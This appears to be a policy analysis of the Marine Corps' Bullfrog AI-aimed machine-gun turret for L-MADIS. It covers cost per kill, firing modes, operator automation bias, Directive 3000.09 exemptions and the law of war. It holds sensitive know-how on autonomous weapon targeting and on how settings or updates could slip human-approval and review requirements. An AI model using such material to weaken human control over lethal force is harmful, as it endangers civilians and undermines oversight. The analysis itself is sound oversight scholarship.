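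A $4 million missile is well spent if it saves a $100 million radar, so comparing the missile's price with the drone's is a little misleading. The shortage of missiles is a more serious problem. The Army's budget for fiscal year 2026 paid for 357 Patriot PAC-3 MSE missiles. Russia launched about twice that many drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night in July 2025. An army that used Patriots against such attacks would soon have none left for ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop.

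That is a strong case for cheap air defense in general, but it is less relevant to L-MADIS, because its crews don't have to choose between Bullfrog and a Patriot. If a quadcopter gets past the jammer, their alternatives to Bullfrog are a Stinger missile, which suits larger targets, or a rifle with a computerized sight. Eric B puts the cost of a Group 1 or 2 drone at $500 to $5,000, so Marines may face drones far cheaper than a Shahed.

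### What $10 buys

The claim that Bullfrog can destroy a drone for $10 predates the Marine Corps deal. In September 2024 DroneLife, a drone news site, reported that the cost per kill was "expected to be around $10". By July 2026 Military Times was quoting the company as saying "as low as $10", which describes a good result rather than an average one. Eric B states a flat "ten dollars per engagement", which is a stronger claim, since some engagements end in a miss.

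ACS's ten-dollar figure can only cover ammunition, and the company does not appear to have published the price per round behind it. The table therefore uses three assumed prices per round. The middle one, a dollar, is plausible for belted military ammunition. The times are based on the M240's rate of fire of 850 rounds a minute.

| Assumed price per round | Rounds for $10 | Time to fire them |
|---|---|---|
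| $0.50 | 20 | 1.4 seconds |
| $1.00 | 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| $1.50 | 6 | 0.4 seconds |

So the claim allows for one short burst, which is sometimes enough to bring down a drone. At a 2025 demonstration in Texas that Reuters attended, a drone fell after about six rounds, which cost about $6 at a dollar each.

A typical kill would probably cost more. The perfectly aimed 14-round burst in the earlier example hits a quadcopter 96 percent of the time at 400 meters and 52 percent at 800. The gun therefore needs an average of about 15 rounds per hit at 400 meters and 27 at 800, which cost $15 and $27 at a dollar a round. A drone that swerves, or that keeps flying after one hit, would raise both figures. The ammunition would still be very cheap even if ACS's figure were too low by a factor of ten.

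### Adding the turret, the crew and the misses

The turret costs far more than the bullets. Its reported price is $350,000. If it serves for five years and its upkeep costs a tenth of that price each year, upkeep adds $175,000. If it also takes up half the working time of a Marine who costs $120,000 a year in pay, benefits and training, that adds $300,000, for a total of $825,000. All of these inputs except the turret's price are assumptions, and the total excludes the cost of fitting the turret to the buggy.

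If we also assume that the crew fires 30 rounds at each drone and stops 80 percent of the drones, it uses about 38 rounds, or $38, for each drone it shoots down, including the rounds it fires at drones that get away.

| Drones shot down in five years | Turret, upkeep and crew, per drone | Ammunition, per drone | Total per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $82,500 | $38 | about $82,500 |
| 100 | $8,250 | $38 | about $8,300 |
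| 1,000 | $825 | $38 | about $860 |

One gun would have to shoot down a drone every two days for five years to reach the last row. If the four Marines who already operate L-MADIS can run the gun without neglecting other duties, the extra half Marine is unnecessary, and the cost for a gun that shoots down 100 drones falls to about $5,300 per drone.

Bullfrog could still be a good buy. Eric B compares it with the Switchblade 300, at $15,000 per kill. Switchblade is a small attack drone for ground targets, but its price is a reasonable stand-in for that of a cheap interceptor. On the assumptions above, Bullfrog becomes cheaper after about 55 kills. The real number is probably lower, because an interceptor also needs a launcher and a crew. A gun could reach that number quickly in a war like the one in Ukraine. On price alone, a unit that meets three drones in five years would do better with a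 few interceptors.

The calculation so far leaves out the damage from drones that the gun fails to stop. With an 80 percent success rate, 25 drones get through for every 100 that it shoots down. If each does $100,000 of damage, that adds $25,000 per kill. With a 95 percent success rate, only about five get through, adding roughly $5,300 per kill. This damage is not a cost of owning Bullfrog, because those drones would have done the same damage without the gun, but it matters when the Marines compare Bullfrog with another weapon. Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 percent would save almost $20,000 per kill, compared with $38 from making the ammunition free.

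Even $100,000 underestimates the loss if the drone hits L-MADIS itself, which costs about $4.6 million a pair. These figures also exclude harm to the Marines inside.

### What a short-range gun cannot replace

Bullfrog can protect only what is close to it. Even if the M240 version is effective out to its full 800 meters, guarding a line 10 kilometers long would take at least seven turrets. At a more realistic 400 meters, it would take 13. A single Patriot battery can engage targets tens of kilometers away, and that range accounts for part of its missiles' price.

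A Shahed cruising more than 800 meters up is out of range even when it passes directly over the gun. If it dives at a target beside the vehicle at 50 meters a second, the crew has about 16 seconds to identify it, approve the shot and hit it. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second would cover the same distance in about three seconds. A helicopter can fire at the vehicles from several kilometers away without coming within the gun's range.

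The Marine Corps is buying other weapons for those threats. *Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Potter, Austin and Behning, 2026), testimony given to a House subcommittee on 20 May 2026, lists the Medium-Range Intercept Capability alongside MADIS and L-MADIS. The Medium-Range Intercept Capability combines sensors, a command system and interceptors to protect important sites and forward units. A gun on L-MADIS would save missiles for the targets that need them if enough of the small drones come within a few hundred meters of it.

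### The delivery to Hawaii

In the week of 14 September 2026, the program office finished delivering L-MADIS to another unit, the 1st Low Altitude Air Defense Battalion at Marine Corps Base Hawaii. The battalion had not had the system before. According to an official account in Seapower, training began in August, first in a classroom and then with the equipment in the field. Instructors collected written comments throughout and held a debriefing at the end.

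According to the account, L-MADIS detects, tracks and identifies small drones on the move and defeats them by radio frequency (jamming). Roaten wrote in July that L-MADIS also had "kinetic weapons", probably a reference to the Stinger missiles its crews can use.

No public evidence shows that the Hawaii systems, or any other delivered L-MADIS, carry Bullfrog. The Hawaii systems were delivered only eight weeks after ACS's announcement, and the training had started even earlier. In that time, engineers would have had to mount a 300-pound turret on a light vehicle, connect it to the radar and the crew's displays, and check that it was safe to fire. The program office would also have had to add the gun to the course. The battalion much more likely received the standard jamming version, with any Bullfrog work going on elsewhere.

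As of early December 2026, neither ACS nor the Marine Corps appears to have announced a completed integration, a test on L-MADIS or a production order. Four and a half months is not long for a military prototype, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of trouble. Marine units probably still had no Bullfrog to use against fiber-optic drones.

### The 2027 budget

Breaking Defense reports that the Marine Corps requested about $1.27 billion for GBAD in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. HigherGov's *Ground Based Air Defense* lists a procurement request of $620.2 million for fiscal year 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but the Marine Corps was clearly asking for much more money for air defense.

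Bullfrog may receive very little of that money. The GBAD program also pays for MADIS and for equipment that protects bases from small drones, among other things. In May, Potter and colleagues named L-MADIS as one of the systems that the Corps was fielding and developing further, but did not give its share of the money. The $1.27 billion is also just a request, which Congress can change. No 2027 budget figure for Bullfrog appears to be public. Because ACS announced the prototype agreement in July, the first payments probably came from an earlier budget.

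Cost is unlikely to stop the Marines from buying more turrets. At $350,000 each, one for every planned L-MADIS would cost $7.35 million, before installation and spare parts. That is less than 1 percent of the GBAD request and only a little more than the prototype agreement. The order would also be small for ACS, which investors value at $2.2 billion, so the company needs the Marines mainly to attract other customers.

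## The objection that Bullfrog can target people, and what human approval controls

The dispute of July 2026 began when two technology news sites, The Register and TechSpot, noticed that the turret in ACS's own video moves from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot first wrote that there appeared to be "no visible software protections" to stop Bullfrog from identifying people as targets, but it changed its text after ACS replied to The Register.

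The critics were technology reporters rather than weapons specialists, and no specialist in arms control or the law of war appears to have joined the July dispute by name. In Taiwan, TechNews' *美軍陸戰隊引進「牛蛙」AI 武器站，反無人機系統背後隱含自動殺傷風險* (2026) also cited a hidden risk of automated killing in its headline. Reporters who write for military readers covered the same announcement without raising the issue. Sampson opens with company footage of Bullfrog shooting at a drone and re-aiming with nobody's finger on the trigger, but neither Sampson nor Breaking Defense mentions people as targets.

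The video is fairly weak evidence by itself. TechSpot describes "targets on the ground", which might not be people, and doesn't say whether the software or an operator chose them. A viewer also can't tell which protections were switched on. The footage does show that the mount can aim down at things on the ground.

TechSpot's first wording also did not distinguish between recognizing a person and treating that person as a target. The software has to recognize people to avoid shooting them, for example if a Marine walks in front of the barrel while Bullfrog is following a low drone. Recognizing people could therefore be a safety feature or a targeting feature, depending on how the software responds.

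### What the company's reply leaves open

ACS accepted that Bullfrog can identify and target people. It said that software guards against "fully autonomous engagement" of them, and that the gun cannot engage people without human oversight. If that is true, TechSpot's first claim was wrong, but ACS promised less than it seems to have.

"Fully autonomous" often means that nobody is watching. "Operator supervision" can mean that the gun fires unless a person stops it, which many engineers would call human oversight. ACS could therefore keep both promises and still sell a gun that fires on a person without a Marine's approval, as long as a Marine is watching. The company probably didn't mean this, since it says elsewhere that a person must give the final confirmation. Still, it chose vaguer wording when it could have said that the gun cannot fire at anyone until an operator approves that target.

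It is also unclear how the guard works. It might block the trigger for every target until the operator approves, which would work even if the software could not identify the target. Or it might let the gun fire at drones without approval but require approval when the software detects a person. Even if the software recognized 99 people out of 100, this second kind of guard would not protect the hundredth, who might be crouching behind a wall with only a helmet and a backpack showing.

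ACS did not say whether anyone can change the guard. It might be code only the company can alter, an option for the buyer, or a setting on the crew's screen. An older remark suggests that the customer has some say. According to Futurism, ACS's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, told Wired that the system was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the government still had to decide what it wanted. Cooper was talking about the whole system, not specifically about shooting people. Futurism added that humans still had to approve before Bullfrog fired.

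Cooper's remark and the July reply can both be true. Bullfrog may be able to fire without approval, and ACS may have added a rule that prevents it from doing so against people. But if that rule is in software, the company could presumably remove it.

### Published accounts of the firing modes

Reporters have given several accounts of how Bullfrog is fired, often in the company's words. In 2024, ACS claimed that Bullfrog handles everything from detection to defeat by itself, without mentioning authorization. Defense Advancement's *Successful Demonstration of C-UAS Kinetic Defeat Solution at TREX 2024* repeats that claim. Seven months later, Mathews wrote that a human presses a button for the system to shoot.

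| Account | Date | Description | Arrangement it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Advancement | 2024 | Software does everything from detection to defeat | Full autonomy, at least as a capability |
| Futurism | 2024 | A human must approve, but the system could run without one | Authorization in use, full autonomy possible |
| Mathews | March 2025 | A human presses a button to fire | Authorization |
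| Sengupta | November 2025 | "Fully autonomous", with a human "on the loop" | Supervision |
| Eric B | July 2026 | Autonomous or semi-autonomous modes, but an operator authorizes every engagement | Authorization |
| TechSpot | July 2026 | Software presents a target to an operator for approval | Authorization |

The simplest explanation that reconciles these accounts is that Bullfrog can run in more than one mode and its American users keep it in the one that requires human approval. Eric B comes close to saying this.

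Sengupta is the exception in using "on the loop", which may just be imprecise wording, since many writers confuse it with "in the loop". But the article is about the sale to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and those customers might run the gun differently. ACS has not published the settings it ships to any customer, so an assurance about the American version may not hold for the exported one.

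ACS also told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect the company, because it automates aiming while humans stay "in full control". But the operator has full control only over whether the gun fires, assuming the button works as ACS says, and has much less control over which objects come up for a decision and how the system labels them on screen.

### What "tactical overwatch" meant

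The Army contest that Bullfrog won is another reason to suspect a wider use. Allen Control Systems announced that the Army had recognized the gun as one of the most innovative solutions for "tactical overwatch", but did not define the term. Soldiers generally use "overwatch" to mean that one group takes a position with a good view and stands ready to shoot at whatever threatens another group as it moves. For most of the term's history, those threats were mainly enemy soldiers.

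*Army launches xTechOverwatch competition to advance autonomous capabilities* (Smoot, 2025) describes a search for autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and sensor networks, which is broader than the contest's name suggests. It doesn't define overwatch either. Up to 20 winners could apply for the same award of up to $2 million, so the Army was not choosing just one gun for one job.

The Defense Post's *Swarmbotics Wins US Army Contract for Swarming Ground Robots* reports that the Army chose 40 finalists from more than 630 submissions. The finalists had to demonstrate systems that could adapt to terrain, take up good overwatch positions and carry out missions "with minimal human intervention". An unarmed scout robot could meet these requirements. One winner, FieldAI Federal, made software that lets robots cross rough ground without GPS. According to the article, ACS entered Bullfrog for counter-drone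 missions.

The award is therefore poor evidence that the Army plans to use Bullfrog against people. But ACS's sales language in the same announcement, which says Bullfrog lets a weapon achieve "precise engagements at any target", suggests that the company doesn't see drones as the only targets. In its July statement about the Marines, reported by Janes, ACS wrote only of countering "low-cost weaponized drones".

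### What changes when software finds the target

A good defense of Bullfrog is that, if a human approves its targets, the turret does nothing to people that American troops cannot already do. Its M240 is an infantry machine gun, meant for shooting at people long before anyone aimed it at a quadcopter. Remotely controlled stations such as CROWS already let a gunner inside an armored vehicle aim at a person, lock the sight on and fire.

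Bullfrog might even allow more careful fire at people than a manned gun does. A gunner standing in an open hatch may shoot early out of fear, while an operator under cover can wait a few seconds longer. An accurate gun also sends fewer bullets toward bystanders.

Like ACS, the Navy is automating this work, according to the Department of War. Its Automated Remote Engagement System adds automatic detection and tracking to weapons that were never meant only for drones, ranging from a .50-caliber gun on an unmanned boat to the 30 mm cannon on a Bradley. Ben Goldman, the engineer in charge, said the goal was to increase automation and help operators engage targets faster.

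The crew of an L-MADIS buggy would also have a reason to use Bullfrog against people. It might be the only machine gun mounted on the vehicles, so if enemy infantry ambushed the crew, they would want to shoot back with it. Few Marines would want ACS to add a safeguard that prevented this.

Automatic recognition changes the order in which the operator thinks. Before aiming at somebody, a CROWS gunner usually has a reason to look at them, such as a muzzle flash, a radio call, or the fact that they have been watching the road for an hour. That search is part of judging whether to shoot. Bullfrog's operator could instead begin with a person the software has already picked out, and then look for a reason to shoot or not.

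Automatic aiming also lets one person make more of these decisions. If a gunner needs 10 seconds to find a target and aim, and another three to decide, that allows between four and five engagements a minute. If software finds the target and aims, the same three-second decision allows 20 engagements. The operator has as long to decide on each target as before, but makes about four times as many decisions a minute, so fatigue and habit have more chances to affect a decision.

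A turret built to hit drones would be very accurate against people, who are bigger and slower. At 800 meters, a perfectly aimed burst would put about 5 percent of its bullets into a small quadcopter, but about two-thirds into a person standing in the open. When an ordinary gunner's first burst misses, people sometimes have a moment to realize that the target is a civilian, but with Bullfrog they would rarely have that chance.

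ACS or a customer could also add a new type of target through a software update, which would be hard to see from outside because the turret would look the same.

### How many seconds the operator gets

TechSpot also complained that human oversight comes down to a single decision, possibly made under pressure and based largely on information from the software. This objection is stronger than the one about missing protections, because it would still apply if everything in ACS's reply were true. Its strength depends partly on how much time the operator has to decide.

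A drone flying straight at the gun at 30 meters a second crosses the gun's 800-meter range in about 27 seconds. At 50 meters a second, it takes 16. Suppose the software needs three seconds to confirm the target and display it, and the gun needs another three to fire two short bursts with a correction in between. The crew also wants the drone down at least 100 meters away, so that neither the explosion nor the wreckage reaches them. The table shows how much time this leaves the operator to decide whether to fire.

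| Drone's speed | Software first spots it at 800 m | Software first spots it at 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 29 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 30 m/s | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 50 m/s | 8 seconds | None |

An operator with seventeen seconds can study the picture and ask a neighboring unit whether the drone is theirs, provided somebody answers promptly, but four seconds is only enough time to press a button. A drone that comes over a nearby tree line could easily leave the operator with only the four seconds shown in the right-hand column.

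The operator has less time for each decision when several drones arrive at once. If four approach together at 30 meters a second and the software spots them at 800 meters, the gun needs 12 seconds to fire at all of them. That leaves about eight seconds for four decisions, or two seconds each, unless the operator can consider the next drone while the gun is firing at the previous one. The operator would probably approve all four as a group.

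Earlier warning gives the operator more time to decide. If a drone flies at 30 meters a second, detecting it 300 meters farther away adds 10 seconds, and the L-MADIS radar should often detect a drone well before it comes within range of the gun. The operator needs to use that time to consult another source, such as a map of friendly drones or a radio call. These don't depend on the image the software has already classified, so they might reveal who launched a distant quadcopter when looking at it for longer would not.

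People are much slower than drones. Someone walking toward the gun takes about nine minutes to cover 800 meters, and a car at 20 meters a second takes 40 seconds. An operator who had to approve a shot at a person would therefore often have time to check the target. The exception is a person who is already shooting, but the operator can learn a good deal from the shooting itself.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

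People may accept a machine's judgment even when they have time to disagree. In 2003, Patriot crews approved targets that their screens had misclassified, and psychologists have since tried to measure how readily people defer to machines when deciding whether to shoot.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with a total of more than 500 people. Each participant played an armed drone operator and saw a rapid series of pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

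The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer roughly 60 percent of the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their first answers had been right about 70 percent of the time, and their final ones were right little more than half the time. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. They had also told them that the robot could be wrong.

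Someone who knows they are right 70 percent of the time should usually defer to an adviser they know is right 90 percent of the time. The participants' mistake was to defer to an adviser that had never shown it was accurate. They also had to rely on memory because the marked picture was gone, while a Bullfrog operator could keep looking at the target. The experiment probably overstates how often a Marine with a clear live picture would defer, and is more realistic for a Marine with a blurred one.

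In a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an airplane, rather than a person, was friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, and some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system before choosing again. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

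People with the least experience with AI were slightly wary of the machine. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This is slightly worrying for a gun that soldiers can learn quickly. The soldiers at Fort Irwin qualified in less than half an hour, according to ACS's announcement in Defense and Munitions. That is probably enough time to learn the controls and see the gun work, but not to learn when its recognition fails.

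Two older experiments are closer to finding people on a battlefield. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students photographs of the ground at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, trust went back up, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

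In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people took part in a shooting simulation with an aid that could identify friendly soldiers by their transponders. It labeled everyone else "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder had failed. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the aid was, and that half adjusted their readiness to shoot more sensibly as the reliability changed.

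None of these experiments tested trained Marines with a real gun, and 24 people is a small sample. Training should help, although the Patriot crews had plenty, and some of it made them trust the system more. The age of the studies matters less than it would for a test of AI, because the researchers set the quality of the advice and measured how people responded to it. Better software would make mistakes rarer, but it might also make operators worse at noticing them, because a person who has pressed "approve" 500 times without a problem has little reason to check the next request carefully.

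ACS and the military do not appear to have published any comparable test of Bullfrog's operators. It would be fairly easy to show operators a mixture of hostile drones, friendly drones, birds and people on the screen, label some of them wrongly, and count how many of the wrong labels the operators approve.

### From drones to people

Human approval prevents mistaken shots only when operators catch the software's errors. Suppose an operator must approve every shot, and one in 20 of the targets the software presents is wrong. If operators catch 90 percent of the wrong targets, one in 200 of all presented targets ends in a mistaken shot. If they catch only a third, one in 30 does.

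With drones, deferring to the software may often be right. A well-trained system could be better than a tired Marine at telling a distant quadcopter from a bird, and shooting at a bird mostly wastes ammunition. Deferring is more dangerous when the drone might be friendly, because the software may have no information about whose drone it is.

With people, nearly all of the difficulty is of this second kind. Modern software recognizes a human shape easily, so a "person" label is likely to be correct, but it gives the operator almost no basis for deciding whether to shoot. Whether that person is an enemy soldier, a shepherd with a rifle or somebody trying to surrender often depends on things a camera doesn't show, such as what happened five minutes earlier.

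A label that reads "armed person" or "threat" would be worse, because it appears to tell the operator whether the person is a target. If a street has 100 people, two of them attackers, and the software flags 95 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else, it will flag on average about two attackers and five bystanders, so roughly seven in ten flags will be wrong. An operator who followed the flags as readily as Holbrook's participants followed the robot would shoot mostly bystanders. No public information indicates that Bullfrog labels people this way, but ACS has not described what the operator sees when the camera is on a person.

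Some designs should make human approval more effective. Wang and colleagues' result suggests telling operators how reliable the software is, preferably for the target and distance in front of them rather than as one overall figure. Dzindolet and colleagues' result suggests that a general explanation of why the software errs can backfire. Asking operators to commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's may not be enough, since Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds.

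The Marines could also slip false targets into routine practice, as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep screeners alert. Operators who know that some targets are false have a reason to examine each one. The Marines could do this only with the gun unloaded or in a simulator, so it would test habits rather than behavior in combat.

The Marines could also make it less convenient to shoot at people than at drones. The software might stop following a target as soon as it recognized a person, leaving the crew to aim by hand as they would with an ordinary remote station. They could still defend themselves in an ambush, but a gunner would have to choose the target. This would answer much of the July objection, but it would slow the crew somewhat in a firefight and depend on the software recognizing people correctly.

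If the crew used Bullfrog's no-fire settings to keep the barrel at least 5 degrees above the horizontal, the gun couldn't hit anyone standing on flat ground nearby, however the software classified them. People on a hillside or an upper floor would still be at risk. But drones can fly low too. A drone approaching at a height of 10 meters would stay below the limit until it was about 115 meters away, and at 30 meters a second that would leave less than four seconds to shoot it down. The crew would probably switch the limit off wherever they expected low drones, unless it were a steel stop that they couldn't remove in the field.

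## The rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to December 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, mainly determines whether the Marines may let Bullfrog fire without an operator's approval. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The law of war also applies, but it was written for human soldiers and doesn't mention software. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

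### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It was intended to make "unintended engagements", or attacks on something nobody meant to attack, less likely. The directive's list of possible causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

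The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls this the first major update. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI and a flowchart for deciding which weapons need special approval. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) points out that the directive still did not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the risks.

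The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander who decides where and when to switch on a gun exercises some judgment, even if software then picks every target.

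Under other, more concrete requirements, a weapon must stop or prompt its operator for more input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the operator intended. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. A Marine looking at Bullfrog's screen should therefore be able to tell whether the gun is waiting for approval.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive these approvals, but not the separate legal review.

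It is hard to know how often the Pentagon has used the review process. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. When asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The military may have built nothing that needed the review or treated everything it built as exempt.

### The exemptions

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review, and two of the exemptions could cover Bullfrog. One is for semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. This exemption applies to lethal force and does not exclude people as targets.

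The other is for operator-supervised weapons used "to select and engage materiel targets for local defense". Materiel means equipment, so this covers drones but not people. The 2012 version also excluded people, ruling out "selecting humans as targets". The weapon must also be intercepting a "time-critical or saturation" attack, one that leaves little time to react or comes in overwhelming numbers. It must be defending either an occupied installation or a platform with people aboard, such as a ship or vehicle.

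Phalanx on a warship clearly fits that description, but L-MADIS is a harder case. If a drone dives at the buggies with the crew aboard, a supervised Bullfrog could shoot it down under the exemption. But a squad walking 200 meters ahead is neither an installation nor a platform, so the exemption, read literally, does not cover a supervised gun that protects only the squad. Pentagon lawyers may well read it more generously, since the crew often can't tell which Marines a drone is going to attack. A scout drone circling overhead is also a doubtful case, because it may not be attacking anyone.

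The remaining exemptions, both limited to materiel targets, cover the supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Jamming falls under the second, so the Marines could probably automate the L-MADIS jammer completely without senior review, though they could not do the same with the gun.

### Bullfrog in four cases

The table shows how the 2023 text would apply to Bullfrog if the Marines intended to use the gun only in the way each row describes.

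| Target | Arrangement | Senior review required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Operator authorization | No | The gun is semi-autonomous, because an operator selects the target |
| Drone | Operator supervision | No, if the gun is defending a crewed vehicle or occupied base against a time-critical or saturation attack; otherwise yes | The gun is autonomous, but the exemption for local defense covers equipment as a target |
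| Person | Operator authorization | No | The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not exclude people |
| Person | Operator supervision | Yes | The gun is autonomous, and a person is not materiel |

As the third row shows, Pentagon policy doesn't require senior review for a gun that finds a person, follows them and aims at them, as long as an operator selects that person before it fires. The directive still requires testing, training and suitable controls for such a gun, and the operator must obey the law of war.

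The answers for operator authorization change if Bullfrog also has an autonomous mode that the Marines intend to use. The directive requires the review for weapons with both kinds of mode unless an exemption applies, and Eric B says Bullfrog has both. If the Marines intend to use the autonomous mode only for supervised defense of the vehicles against drones, the local-defense exemption should cover it. If they also intend to use it against people, the whole weapon needs the review, even if the crew usually approves every shot.

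The exemption depends heavily on the word "intended". Just Security notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", although they can operate fully autonomously. The Marine Corps could therefore treat a Bullfrog as exempt even if it were technically able to fire at people by itself, provided that nobody planned to use it that way. ACS says its software prevents fully autonomous attacks on people. If so, the exemption would rest on a technical limit as well as on intended use.

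Changing one setting can move the gun from one row to another. Suppose the crew's screen has a switch for requiring operator approval, and the software can target both drones and people. Eight drones attack at once, and the crew turns approval off because nobody can check eight targets in time. The exemption for local defense covers this. An hour later, enemy infantry approach with approval still off. Nobody decided to use the gun this way, but it is now selecting and shooting people by itself, which requires a review that never took place.

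ACS could prevent this by having the software drop people from its target list whenever the crew turns approval off. Public descriptions of Bullfrog do not show whether it has either setting.

Software updates raise the same issue more gradually. If an update makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, the directive treats it as a new weapon for review purposes. An approved autonomous weapon needs another review if its algorithms or intended targets "substantially differ" from the approved ones. Officials have to judge what counts as substantial, so a series of small updates could be hard to classify.

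The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to make programs record why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. This applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so buying Bullfrog through a prototype OTA does not avoid the requirement. The Marine Corps should have such a record by the time it fields the gun, and publishing it would answer much of the July objection.

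### The 2026 rewrite and Congress

The directive was due to change soon after the Marines selected Bullfrog. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed a Washington Post report that as of late September the government had still not published a new version. None appears to be public as of early December.

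Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. For Bullfrog, the most important change would be removing the word "materiel" from the local-defense exemption, which would let a supervised gun fire on a base's human attackers without senior review.

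Hegseth had already told the Pentagon in January 2026 to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, Liang reports. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the January instruction applies to software like Bullfrog's. If it does, ACS might have trouble insisting on a block that a military customer wanted removed.

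Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires notice of waivers under the directive. None of these provisions requires a person to approve a target. If Bullfrog went through senior review, they would help members of Congress find out, but the public might not.

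In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2027, according to Liang. The rules would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

### The law of war

The law of war applies to Bullfrog at every setting, and the people who use the gun are responsible for following it. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. American forces still accept its main principles, and the directive requires anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow the law of war.

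Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians. An enemy drone carrying a grenade is a military object, so the operator mostly has to establish that a drone is hostile. A television crew's quadcopter looks much the same. With people, the operator has to judge status and behavior. Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets, but a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and carrying a rifle does not prove that someone is taking part. The Protocol requires that a person be treated as a civilian if there is doubt, and the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023.

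Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This matters even when Bullfrog shoots only at drones, because bullets that miss come down somewhere. Suppose a drone with an explosive charge is diving at a truck full of Marines, and two farmers are working in a large field behind it. A short burst is probably lawful, but the same burst at a scout drone hovering in front of an apartment building probably isn't. Both targets are drones, so software would need much more information than the type of target to tell the two cases apart.

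Under operator authorization, the Marine can weigh this for each burst, but under supervision the commander has to do most of the weighing beforehand, for situations nobody has seen yet. That is easier on an empty coast than in a town where the streets are crowded at noon and emptier at other times.

The law also requires precautions. Attackers must do what is feasible to check their target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military. An L-MADIS crew could jam a radio-controlled drone instead of shooting at it, or wait to shoot until it had passed a village. No-fire zones would also help, but only if the crew updated them as the vehicle moved.

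Soldiers may not attack someone who is clearly surrendering, or who is too badly wounded to fight and is not trying to. An accurate gun makes this rule harder to apply because the situation can change during a burst. A soldier might drop his weapon after the first three rounds, with perhaps half a second of the burst left. An operator might stop the next burst, but software that recognizes only "person" would not detect the surrender. To detect it, image recognition would have to handle many forms of surrender, from raised hands to a white shirt on a stick.

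Protocol I also requires countries to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States reviews weapons under its own rules. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, and Bullfrog would easily pass that test. Deciding which uses the review covers is harder. Lawyers who approved a gun for shooting at drones would not necessarily have considered how its software responds to a wounded soldier.

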